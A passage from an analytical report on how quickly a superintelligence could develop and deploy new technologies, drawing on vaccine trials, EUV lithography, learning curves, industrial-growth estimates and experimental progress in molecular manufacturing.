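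An actor willing to harm people could shorten the trial much further by vaccinating volunteers and then deliberately infecting them, instead of waiting for them to catch the virus. British researchers infected unvaccinated volunteers in 2021, and just over half became ill or tested positive. At that rate, a trial with 100 vaccinated and 100 unvaccinated people would produce about 50 infections in the unvaccinated group and perhaps three in the other, which is more than enough to show that the vaccine works. With 28 days between doses, as for Moderna's vaccine, two weeks for protection to develop and two weeks to watch for infection, the trial would take 56 days. Adding 27 days to design and make the vaccine brings the total to 83 days instead of 342, if a suitable stock of the virus is ready.

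Besides harming volunteers, such a trial would leave much unknown. If none of a hundred vaccinated people has a serious side effect, that shows only that the rate is probably below 3%, and 3% of a billion people is 30 million. Testing healthy young volunteers also reveals little about how a vaccine works in old people. Russia took a similar but smaller risk when it registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after testing it on 76 people and before Phase 3 had begun. A later trial reported 92% efficacy, though outside scientists questioned the data. The precautions that Russia skipped sometimes save lives. In August 2025 the company Schrödinger stopped developing the drug SGR-2921 after the treatment contributed to two deaths, according to IntuitionLabs.

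Even an actor that ignored safety could not learn in a month whether rentosertib still helps after a year. It could give the drug to everyone at once, but it would still have to wait for late effects to appear.

An AI could take more shortcuts in proving reliability when a machine puts nobody at risk. If a space probe has a 70% chance of working, the AI could launch ten of them instead of proving that any single one was reliable. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 6 in a million. But copies give no protection against a fault they all share. Ten copies of the Mars probe that NASA lost to a mix-up of units would all have flown too close to the planet.

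Some caution would make sense even without regulators. An AI that drew all its electricity from a new kind of power plant would be in serious trouble if every plant corroded through in its fifth year. It could switch the new plants on as soon as they worked, but it would have good reason to keep its conventional plants in repair until the oldest test plant of the new kind was well past five years old.

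## Getting from a working design to production

A correct design can be impossible to make if the materials and machines it requires don't exist yet. Somebody then has to develop them, and each may need its own rounds of building and testing.

Suppose a product needs a new material, the material needs a new furnace, and the furnace needs a new heating element. If each takes six months to get right, and work on each starts only when the thing it depends on is finished, the material won't be ready for a year and a half. A superintelligence could start all three at once if it could predict how the heating element would behave, or leave enough margin in the designs for its prediction to be wrong. But if the heating element turned out worse than expected, it might have to redesign the furnace and the material too.

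### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light from a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. Shorter wavelengths can print finer details. The best older machines use ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nanometres.

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese company NTT, began considering such short wavelengths in 1984. Glass absorbs EUV light, so he needed mirrors instead of lenses, and no suitable mirrors were available. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, he then came across a paper on a new kind of mirror made of many thin layers. Kinoshita (2005) recalled that colleagues studying superconducting films had also made a layered film, of tungsten and carbon, and that this let his project start immediately. He might have waited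 much longer if people in other fields had not been developing what he needed.

He presented the first images in 1986, with details 4 micrometres wide. Researchers at AT&T printed details of 50 nanometres in 1990, according to Naulleau's *EUV Lithography* (2019). The first products containing EUV-printed chips went on sale 29 years later. The later dates come from Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022), a history published by the Dutch company ASML, and VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024).

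| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Kinoshita presents the first EUV images |
| 1990 | AT&T prints 50-nanometre details |
| 1997 | ASML starts its programme, and American chipmakers form a consortium that hopes for a factory machine in 2004 |
| 2006 | ASML ships its first prototypes |
| 2010 | ASML ships a pre-production machine |
| 2013 | ASML ships a production machine |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with EUV-printed chips |

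In the mid-2000s, EUV lithography still lacked a bright and durable enough light source, defect-free masks, a way to keep the masks clean, durable mirrors, and a good enough resist. The light source took the longest. Each mirror reflects less than 70% of the light, so about 2% is left after ten reflections (0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.018). Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues calculate in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (2017) that the source has to supply more than 200 watts for the machine to print 100 wafers an hour. Their sources produced 10 watts in 2011, 50 in 2013 and 210 by early 2016.

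The source fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across. The laser turns the tin into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. In the 2011 version, about 0.8% of the laser energy that hit the droplets became usable light. Engineers raised this to more than 5%, partly by adding an earlier laser pulse that spreads each droplet into a larger, thinner target for the main pulse.

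More power also brought new problems. The plasma from one droplet distorted the next, so the droplets had to travel faster and further apart. Tin also landed on the large mirror that collects the light. The engineers filled the chamber with hydrogen, which slows the flying tin and reacts with it to form a gas that pumps can remove. But the hydrogen absorbs some of the light. They wanted the most important parts to last 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years. By 2017 they had shown that a collecting mirror could survive more than 100 billion pulses, which is about 23 days of continuous firing.

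A superintelligence could surely have done all this in much less than 33 years, because many of the delays had little to do with physics. The US Department of Energy stopped funding EUV research in the 1990s. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to existing methods. ASML put only a small group on its prototype in 2001, and engineers kept finding ways to get finer details out of the older machines, which made EUV less urgent. A developer with plenty of money and better judgment about technologies would have avoided most of these delays.

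The last few years before the first EUV product are a better guide to the delays that remain when money and commitment are plentiful. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML in return for shares and further EUV development. The first product came seven years later, six years after ASML shipped its production machine. The head of ASML's programme, Jos Benschop, told Hofman that chipmakers had to improve the masks, resists and design software around the machine, and that results from each kept affecting the others. A superintelligence could analyse those results almost instantly, but it would still have to print and measure wafers to get them.

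An EUV machine also has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, as VerWey reports. When ASML tried to raise production from 40 machines a year to about 60 in 2022, its main difficulty was that its suppliers could not expand fast enough.

### Learning curves

Products usually become cheaper as factories make more of them. The engineer T. P. Wright noticed this in aircraft production in 1936. The regular fall in cost as cumulative production grows is called a learning curve, and economists often describe it with Wright's law:

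c = c₀ × (z/z₀)^(−α)

Here z is the number of units made so far, c is the cost of a unit, and z₀ and c₀ are their starting values. The exponent α sets how quickly the cost falls. Each time z doubles, the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives Wright's rate for aircraft as 20%, which makes α about 0.32. After ten doublings, the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original. But ten doublings multiply total production by 1,024, so a company that had built 100 aircraft would have to bring its total to 102,400.

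Wright found that the cost of raw materials fell much more slowly, by about 5% per doubling, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019). At that rate, ten doublings still leave 60% of the original cost.

An AI-run economy could increase production very quickly by running many factories at once. Whether costs would fall equally quickly depends on what causes the learning, which the experience curve alone can't show. If production doubles every two years and the cost falls 20% with each doubling, the cost falls about 10.6% a year. The same data would fit a theory in which engineers make steady progress regardless of how much the factory produces. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that production usually does grow this smoothly, so the two theories give similar forecasts. Falling costs can also cause production to grow,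 because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

The Second World War is a better test, because the US government ordered weapons to win the war, not because they had become cheap. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute about half of the fall in the cost of American military products to production experience and the rest to progress that came with time. If the same split applied to Wright's aircraft, ten sudden doublings without the progress that comes with time would cut costs to about 33% of the original instead of 11% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

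Development could still be fast, because progress that came with time presumably included a lot of engineering, which a superintelligence could do faster. It is harder to say how much of that engineering depends on observing failures in a real factory.

### What people learn from a new machine

To find out how people learn by doing, von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, studied two new machines in a computer manufacturer's factories. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the boards. After installation, the factories reported 27 problems that were serious enough to fix and whose causes engineers had identified. People had known about five of them beforehand. The other 22, or 81%, came to light only in use. (The 27 leave out any faults that the developers had already fixed in the laboratory, so the study doesn't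 show that 81% of all faults escape testing.)

For 15 of the 22 surprises, the information needed to foresee the problem already existed when the engineers designed the machine.

| Where the information was | Surprises |
|---|---|
| The designers had it but did not see that it mattered | 10 |
| The factory had it but the designers did not | 5 |
| It did not exist until after installation | 7 |

The designers knew, for example, that the factory put solder paste on its boards, but they used sticky tape in the laboratory because solder would have meant following rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid sideways off the firm mounds of paste. In another case, the sample boards the factory sent the designers all happened to be green. Nobody had thought to mention that the factory also used yellow boards, and the machine's camera could not read some of them.

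The seven later surprises came from changes people made. Engineers working on a different problem thinned the plastic coating on the boards, and the inspection machine's laser began to reflect off the metal underneath. An AI that ran the whole factory could have checked how that change would affect every machine before making it.

A superintelligence might therefore have foreseen most of these problems, but they were harder to foresee than they look in hindsight. A circuit board has many properties, and its colour became important only when the designers chose a camera that had trouble with yellow. An AI could check far more combinations of properties and design choices than people can, but to catch this problem it would have to know about the yellow boards. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997) adds that people find different clues about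 what is wrong with a machine in different places, which suggests that the AI would benefit from good sensors in the factory as well as good plans.

Two machines from one company are a small sample. Most of the mismatches present from the start showed up within a month of installation, which is the most encouraging finding for fast development. If that is typical, a superintelligence would spend a few months, rather than years, dealing with unexpected problems in a new factory, unless fixing one fault keeps exposing another, as it did with the EUV light source.

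### Factories that build factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note for Forethought, argues that advanced AI could make production grow extremely fast and describes three stages of this growth.

AI would begin by directing human workers, for instance through phones with cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double what each worker produces, that better-run companies could triple output, and that people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would increase output roughly tenfold without new physical technology. That figure is probably too high for industries whose machines, such as furnaces, already run at full speed, because better instructions to workers wouldn't make the machines faster.

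Robots would then take over physical work and build more robots and factories. US manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so if they made nothing else, they could double that stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman management could cut this to a year or less. They check the figure by imagining a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but doubling that fast would require building new factories in weeks, while ordinary ones take a year or two.

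In the final stage, nanotechnology would let the amount of physical labour double in days or weeks. The evidence for this is much weaker. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, but Denain and Ho consider such comparisons weak evidence about machines. The note also extends learning curves over a billionfold increase in the number of robots. Its middle estimate of the doubling time is a few hours, and its most aggressive is less than a second. No factory could build a robot in less than a second, so the curve has to flatten at some point, but the calculation doesn't show where.

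In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for the robot stage by a different method. He uses government tables of what 402 American industries bought from each other in 2017. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. But today's economy has few robots that can work on their own, and the machine tools for making them are scarce, so he expects total output to take several years to double the first time and electricity generation to take about four.

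These estimates mostly cover copying what industry already knows how to make. Copying the factories of 1990 a thousand times would have produced many chips but no EUV machine. The extra factories would still have helped develop one, because engineers could have built and tested many light sources at once.

### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder asks how fast energy production could grow if engineers designed it for rapid copying. Denain and Ho know of no other public work that combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI.

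His solar panels are thin plastic films that robots unroll across the ground and staple down. Each film contains two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Batteries made mostly of iron store power for the night. Every component can be much lighter than in a normal solar installation because it is meant to last one year instead of about 25.

Making the system, including storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, takes 0.90 megajoules per watt of average output. One watt is 86,400 joules a day, so the system generates the energy used to make it in 10.4 days. Today's large silicon installations take about a year. If all the power went into making more of the system, it could double in about a week (10.4 × ln 2 ≈ 7.2 days). Including the time to process materials and the energy to build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across the four versions Binder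 considers, it ranges from 9 to 23 days, and slow transport could stretch it to about a month.

Some of the technology still needs work. Perovskite cells of this kind have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on a large scale, and Binder's panels have to survive a year outdoors at about 25%. One battery catalyst has run for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 in a year, but using a simpler catalyst would only lower the storage efficiency from about 55% to 50%. Even panels that failed early might not slow the growth much, because with a doubling time of 16 days, only about 2% of the panels would be more than three months old. Their short life would become expensive later, when growth slowed and the owners had to keep replacing the whole system.

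| Estimate | Doubling time | What it takes as already developed |
|---|---|---|
| Early robot factories (Davidson and Hadshar) | about a year | AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies, and robots that can do all physical work |
| Automated economy using 2017 methods (Binder) | about a year, after a slower start | AI that can do people's cognitive work, and affordable robots for it to operate |
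| Minimal solar power (*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*) | 9 to 23 days | abundant robot labour, mass-produced perovskite panels, and lightweight factories for every part |
| Nanotechnology (Davidson and Hadshar) | days or weeks | very small machines that can build a wide range of structures |

Binder allows for decades of engineering advances, so his doubling time applies only after that engineering is finished. It is also a limit set by energy alone. He thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips could plausibly hold growth back more, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

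If the first doubling of the economy takes several years, a superintelligence trying to meet Cotra's deadline of a year or two would have to work mainly with existing factories. It could convert some of them, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, but it would have good reason to prefer inventions that existing machines can make, or that need only one or two new tools. The size of today's industry would matter much less for an invention that could start small and make its own tools and copies of itself, which is a large part of the appeal of molecular manufacturing.

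## Molecular manufacturing as a test of the whole argument

Molecular manufacturing often comes up in this debate because it would combine almost everything the fast forecast depends on. Its machines could copy themselves and make products that perform close to physical limits. A factory that put nearly every atom in its intended place would leave very few of the flaws that weaken carbon fibre.

It is also a good test because people have calculated a great deal about it and built very little. The physics is well known, and Drexler chose parts that would be as predictable as possible. If thinking can't replace most experiments here, it will probably do worse where the physics is less certain.

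### What *Nanosystems* proposes

Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, is the main work of exploratory engineering on molecular manufacturing. It describes a factory that could fit on a desk. Conveyors carry small molecules to mechanisms tens to hundreds of nanometres across. In a process called mechanosynthesis, these mechanisms press each molecule against a chosen spot on the product so that it bonds there. Larger devices then join the pieces into bigger ones, up to products people can see, including parts for more factories.

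In ordinary chemistry, dissolved molecules collide at random, so chemists have to choose ones that react only in the right place. Drexler's machines would control where each reaction happens. They would work without liquid, so they could build with hard materials such as diamond.

Chemists doubted that machines this small could be accurate enough. *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990) reports Robert Silby of MIT's objection that molecules aren't rigid, because they vibrate and bend. *Nanosystems* addresses this with a central calculation of how far heat shakes the end of an arm. The typical distance is √(kT/s), where s is the arm's stiffness and kT is the same thermal energy as in the Landauer limit. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the roughly 0.15 nanometres between bonded carbon atoms.

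Suppose a reaction works only if the tool is within 0.1 nanometres of its target in one direction. This arm would miss about once in a million attempts, but an arm a tenth as stiff would miss about once in eight attempts. Silby was right that molecules vibrate, and Drexler's answer is to use materials stiff enough that the vibration doesn't matter.

The proposed factories would also be fast. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, Drexler imagines molecules one nanometre apart on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres per second, which would allow 100 million reactions per second. He cuts this to one million to account for everything else the factory has to do, and estimates that a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, given enough energy and cooling.

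The estimate is at least consistent with the size of the machines. A cube of diamond 100 nanometres across contains about 176 million atoms. A device of that size that placed a million atoms a second, one at a time, would take about three minutes to place as many atoms as it contains.

*Nanosystems* is much less complete as a guide to building the first factory. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he had not written extensively about how to get from machines that work in liquid to machines that work dry. He also listed useful work remaining in 2015: a design language, quantum-chemistry models of the reactions, a catalogue of parts, and concrete designs for products. A superintelligence could do most of this work without a laboratory, but the list shows that the book is far from a set of blueprints.

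### Drexler, Smalley and the National Academies

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought such machines were physically impossible. In 2001 he argued that the fingers of any tiny manipulator would be too fat and too sticky. Because the fingers are made of atoms, too few would fit around a reaction, and an atom would stick to the finger that carried it. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as writing that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers".

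*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the two men's letters to each other. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley criticised. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are held in place by their bonds to each other. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by arguing that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make silicon, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. He asked what other kind of chemistry, if any, Drexler had in mind.

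Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Mechanical positioning would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the angle, the molecules or the neighbouring atoms, or build something else. Smalley replied that a robot arm that pushed two molecules together would usually produce some reaction, but not the intended one. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

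Drexler was right that making materials such as diamond and silicon doesn't require water, since manufacturers already grow both from gases. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but that he had found none willing to endorse Smalley's argument for them.

Smalley's remark about the short list of reactions is harder to dismiss. Drexler's proposal needs only enough reactions to build one useful set of parts, so a designer can avoid any that are hard to control. But in 2003 neither man knew how many reactions were reliable, because hardly anyone had tried any.

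Congress then asked for an independent opinion. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Academies committee's review of the US government's nanotechnology programme, includes a chapter on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible. It concluded that people could calculate what such systems might do, but could not yet reliably predict which reactions they could carry out, how fast and efficient they would be, how often they would make mistakes, or which research path would be best. The report did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could link their models to experimental demonstrations.

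### What experimenters have done with single atoms

Experimenters usually move atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp probe so close to a surface that electrons jump across the gap. In 1989 researchers at IBM used one to slide 35 xenon atoms across nickel to spell the company's name. Those atoms were only weakly bound to the metal, but building a solid object requires strong bonds. These are much harder to control, partly because experimenters don't normally know how the atoms at the tip of the probe are arranged.

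Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the main theorists of molecular manufacturing, helped start a project in the early 2000s to build with diamond. They hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began the experiments in 2008, but after ten months it had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface. Clean diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare. Experimenters can often repair a damaged probe by pressing it into silicon, but diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the probe to a piece of metal and back. The group switched to silicon and had more success.

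The theorists had good reason to choose diamond for its stiffness, but calculating how a tool would behave did not reveal how hard diamond's surface would be to work with. A superintelligence that had read the microscopy literature might well have started with silicon.

Freitas and Merkle now work with CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that has made the most important recent progress. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company inverted the usual arrangement. The probe ends in a flat, clean silicon surface, and tall molecules stand on the sample below it. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. The company can then use the same molecules as tools to build on the probe.

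Each tool is a small cage of atoms with three legs that attach to the silicon and two carbon atoms that point upwards. An iodine atom covers the carbon until a voltage removes it, leaving a very reactive end. The operator lines this end up with a hydrogen atom on the probe, switches off the voltage, and moves the two surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking a new image after each attempt. The hydrogen eventually moved to the tool in 27 of 28 trials.

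Pressing the surfaces together also makes the reaction easier to predict. In the company's calculation, the hydrogen faces a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts (28 kcal/mol) at the larger of two distances, and no barrier once the surfaces are close enough. If the machine can push until the barrier disappears, the barrier's exact height matters much less, and the designer mainly has to predict which bond will break when the tool pulls away.

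In May 2026 the company reported that it could also add atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) started with hydrogen-covered silicon and removed two hydrogen atoms to open a site for a pair of carbon atoms. They placed nine pairs in an X, and also added new pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms.

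A month later, Blue, Morin and colleagues used the same tool on bare silicon (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026). The tool deposited its carbon only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom (Barrera and colleagues) | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on hydrogen-covered silicon (Cowie and colleagues) | 184 of 197 | 93% |
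| Place a second pair beside it (Cowie and colleagues) | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four (Cowie and colleagues) | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair (Cowie and colleagues) | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Leave a carbon pair anywhere on bare silicon (Blue and colleagues) | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool, at 4 kelvin (Blue and colleagues) | 63 of 63 | 100% |
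| The same at 77 kelvin (Blue and colleagues) | 100 of 100 | 100% |

These results overturn some of the pessimism of a few years ago. In 2023 a sceptic could fairly say that nobody had used mechanosynthesis to place even a few carbon atoms at chosen positions. Researchers have now done this, although on silicon rather than diamond, in a vacuum and at very low temperatures. The company identifies its products mainly by comparing images with simulations, and it keeps the underlying data private, which makes the work harder for others to check.

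Smalley's short list now has at least four entries: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, bonding carbon to silicon and bonding carbon to carbon. All of them work without water or anything like an enzyme. But the same tool gave different results on the two silicon surfaces, whose atoms are arranged differently, and this supports part of his argument.

### What the calculations got right

When the tool pulls away after bonding its carbon to the silicon, the carbon stays behind only if its bond to the tool breaks first. In the experiment it nearly always stayed on the silicon, although the calculated bond strengths alone would suggest that it should leave with the tool. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the bond to the tool and 5.139 for the bond to the silicon.

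The calculated difference is only 1.4 kcal/mol, too small to settle the question because chemists expect errors of about that size even from good calculations. A fuller simulation of the whole movement does end with the carbon on the silicon, but such simulations can disagree. In the 2000s, Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues simulated a similar tool meant to leave carbon on diamond. It failed four times out of five in one study and worked every time in a later, more advanced one.

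Calculation was much more useful when the designers avoided a close contest. Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would always pull silicon out and never leave carbon behind. They replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which raised the calculated strength of that bond to 5.488 electronvolts. It was now about 7 kcal/mol stronger than the bond between carbon and silicon. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials. (They also shortened the tool's legs, so the one atom may not deserve all the credit.)

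This design margin, on the scale of a single bond, is good evidence for Drexler's approach. A superintelligence could search millions of possible tools for those whose bonds differ enough in strength that the usual errors don't matter. It would have to measure the others or avoid using them.

### Could the first one work?

Sceptics of the fast forecast argue that nobody could build a self-copying nanomachine in one attempt. Some of the necessary data do not exist, because nobody has seen how the parts behave when they touch. Even a superintelligence would need good laboratories to build prototypes and find out why they failed. These sceptics expect a delay of years but do not claim that the machines are impossible.

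One reply is that complicated electronics built from drawings often work immediately. But circuit board designers use parts that manufacturers have tested thoroughly, and no such parts exist for nanomachines. Even new computer chips rarely work the first time.

Another reply is that the AI could simulate the machine. Sceptics answer that a whole nanomachine is too large to simulate exactly, and that engineers usually test their approximations against experiments. But an AI could work in layers, as chip designers do. It would run its most demanding calculations only on the basic parts, then use the results to check its faster methods. This seems to answer much of the objection for stiff parts with strong bonds, but it is less convincing where surfaces slide over each other or atoms can settle into several arrangements.

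The AI might also get its data from experiments that people ran for other purposes. Sceptics think the missing facts are too specific to nanomachines for this to work. AlphaFold is a reason to doubt the sceptics, but it learned from a huge archive of protein structures, while CBN's three papers report 739 counted trials in total. Quantum chemistry could supply many more examples, but they would be only as reliable as the calculations behind them.

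The remaining reply is to start with biology, which already has working molecular machines. Sceptics point out that making cells cooperate as a controllable machine would itself be a large research project. Proteins outside cells may be a better starting point, because a designer could choose ones that fold predictably.

Drexler would start with proteins too. He described to Open Philanthropy a kind of 3D printer that would assemble itself from biological molecules in water. Motors controlled by light would move its head in steps of about a nanometre. At each chosen site, the head would remove a protective group of atoms, and a building block drifting in the water would attach there. The head would never pick up or release a building block, so this part of the process avoids the sticky fingers problem.

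Such a printer could let designers test new structures almost immediately, but it would be too soft to place single atoms. An arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.2 nanometres at room temperature, more than the length of a carbon bond. The printer would therefore have to build stiffer machines out of larger blocks, and those would have to build even stiffer ones. Drexler suggests introducing mechanical transport while the machines are still in water, then gradually using less water. Each generation would need its own designs and tests, and nobody knows how many generations it would take.

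Around 1995, Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date for molecular manufacturing. In 2015, he did not expect dry nanofactories within another ten years, although he thought a well-organised effort might manage it. He had human researchers in mind, and a superintelligence could presumably work faster, but it would have to save a lot of time even compared with his optimistic guess of ten years.

### From a first tool to a machine that makes machines

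CBN's approach skips the soft machines and starts with hard materials. It shows most clearly which steps a superintelligence could take by thinking.

| Step | What people know | What an AI could compute | What it would have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first tool | Chemists can make tool molecules that stand on silicon | The tool's shape, its bond strengths and a way to make it | How many tools land upright and how well they survive use |
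| A first reaction | At least four kinds work on silicon | The result, if the competing bonds differ clearly in strength | Close contests between bonds, and unfamiliar surfaces |
| Repeated reactions | CBN has placed 18 carbon atoms in one pattern and removed about ten silicon atoms in another | The best order of steps, and which half-built structures are stable | Error rates, and whether tools survive reloading |
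| Machine parts | Designs and simulations exist, but nobody has built such parts this way | Stiffness, fit and approximate friction | Wear, and the effects of misplaced atoms |
| A machine that makes machines | Cells copy themselves, using soft parts in water | Layout, speed, energy use and spare capacity | Faults where parts meet, and how many copies work |

CBN has largely solved the first two steps for a few reactions on silicon. The tools come from ordinary chemistry, so nobody needs a nanomachine to make them. A superintelligence could probably add many more reactions quickly, because each one involves few enough atoms for good calculations, and laboratories could test different tools at the same time.

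Long sequences are much harder because errors accumulate. Multiplying the success rates for the two chains of four carbon atoms gives about a 70% chance of completing both without a mistake. A part that took 1,000 reactions, each with the 97% success rate of CBN's best carbon placement, would have less than one chance in a trillion of being built without a mistake. The company has shown a simple form of repair by removing a misplaced silicon atom, but checking every step with a microscope is slow.

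A short test can't establish a very low error rate, even if every attempt succeeds. By the reliability formula, 100 successes out of 100 show with 95% confidence only that a reaction works at least 97% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in a million attempts would take about three million attempts without a failure. If each took a minute, a hundred microscopes would need about three weeks. A superintelligence with enough microscopes could therefore measure error rates quickly, though it might have to repeat the test whenever it changed the reaction.

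CBN also uses each tool only once: after a tool gives up its carbon, the operator moves to a fresh molecule. Drexler's factory would need tools that picked up new carbon and returned to exactly the same state a million times a second. In simulations from the 2000s, two loaded carbon tools would fuse if their tips met, and a tool could tear hydrogen off its neighbour. A designer could keep the tools apart, but someone would still have to test whether they could be reloaded reliably.

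Half-built parts also have to hold their shape. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms next to the gaps rearranged and formed a new bond. In one case this apparently happened while the microscope was taking an image. Simulations reproduce the final arrangements, so an AI might have predicted them. But it would have to check each intermediate stage of every part as well as the finished design.

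Building a whole machine with today's method would take far too long. At one carbon pair a minute, a single microscope would need about 167 years to place as many atoms as a 100-nanometre cube of diamond contains. The first machine would have to be much smaller, or the method much faster. Much of the delay comes from moving in small steps and taking an image after each one, because the operator doesn't know the exact distance between the surfaces. Better sensors and models could remove many of those steps. A superintelligence could also join larger blocks made by ordinary chemistry instead of placing every atom separately.

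Testing would become much quicker once a machine worked at roughly the speed Drexler calculates. Three million trials would take three seconds, and the parts for a copy would be ready in 17 minutes. A superintelligence could then try several new designs a day. Most of the waiting would come earlier, while the superintelligence still depended on microscopes and on molecules made in ordinary laboratories.

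## What history shows about development times

Most new technologies have taken decades to get from invention to widespread use. But many of them already worked for much of that time, while their makers waited for customers, money or permission. These long delays are therefore weaker evidence than they seem against a forecast that development will take a year or two.

### From invention to widespread use

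*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) traces the histories of 13 technologies, including cars, televisions, lithium-ion batteries and four ways of generating electricity. It generally counts from the first laboratory test of the invention to the year it came into widespread use, defined as 20% of the largest number ever in use (or of the largest generating capacity, for power stations). The median was 32 years. LCD televisions were the fastest, at 20 years, and cars the slowest, at 69.

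They divided each history into two stages at the first commercial sale or, for power stations, the first commercial unit to supply the grid. The table gives the median length of each stage in years. Each median is calculated separately, so the two stages don't sum to the total.

| Technologies (Gross and colleagues) | Invention, development and demonstration | Market growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
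| 5 replacements for existing products | 10 | 15 | 27 |
| 4 products for new markets | 21 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| 4 ways of generating electricity | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| All 13 | 18 | 18 | 32 |

The 13 histories cover 474 years in total, of which 223 (47%) came before the first sale. Those 223 years are the most directly relevant to how fast a superintelligence could develop something that works.

The other 53% depended heavily on buyers and governments. From 1975 to 1990, a European restriction on burning gas for electricity helped keep power stations that combine gas and steam turbines out of Britain. After the restriction ended, they came into widespread use there in five years.

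The 69 years for cars are mostly due to rising incomes and a growing population. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014 and first reached a fifth of that number in 1954, although Ford had been selling the Model T since 1908. If the number of vehicles had stopped growing in 1954, the same method would have dated widespread use to the early 1920s, more than 30 years sooner, even though the car's development would have been the same.

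The division at the first sale is rough. Gross and colleagues stress that research continues long after a product goes on sale, so some of the later years were also development. Some of the earlier years were spent waiting, not on development.

### The formative phase

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, studied a shorter period, the formative phase. It runs from a technology's first use to the start of large-scale growth, while people are still trying and revising designs. The study covered 16 energy technologies, from steam engines to mobile phones. Its main estimates run from the start of regular commercial production to when 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology.

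The average phase lasted 22 years. The shortest was four years, for catalytic cracking, a way of refining oil, and the longest was 85, for the stationary steam engine. Without the steam engine, the average falls to about 18.

These 22 years cover a different period from the experimental phase. They leave out the laboratory work and prototypes that came before regular production, and Bento and Wilson acknowledge this omission as the main drawback of their starting point. They also include years when sales of a working product were growing slowly.

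The formative phase averaged 17 years for technologies that could readily replace an existing one, and 31 years for those that needed new infrastructure or new habits. This difference is only weak evidence because the sample included so few technologies. A technology's size and initial cost didn't explain how long its formative phase lasted.

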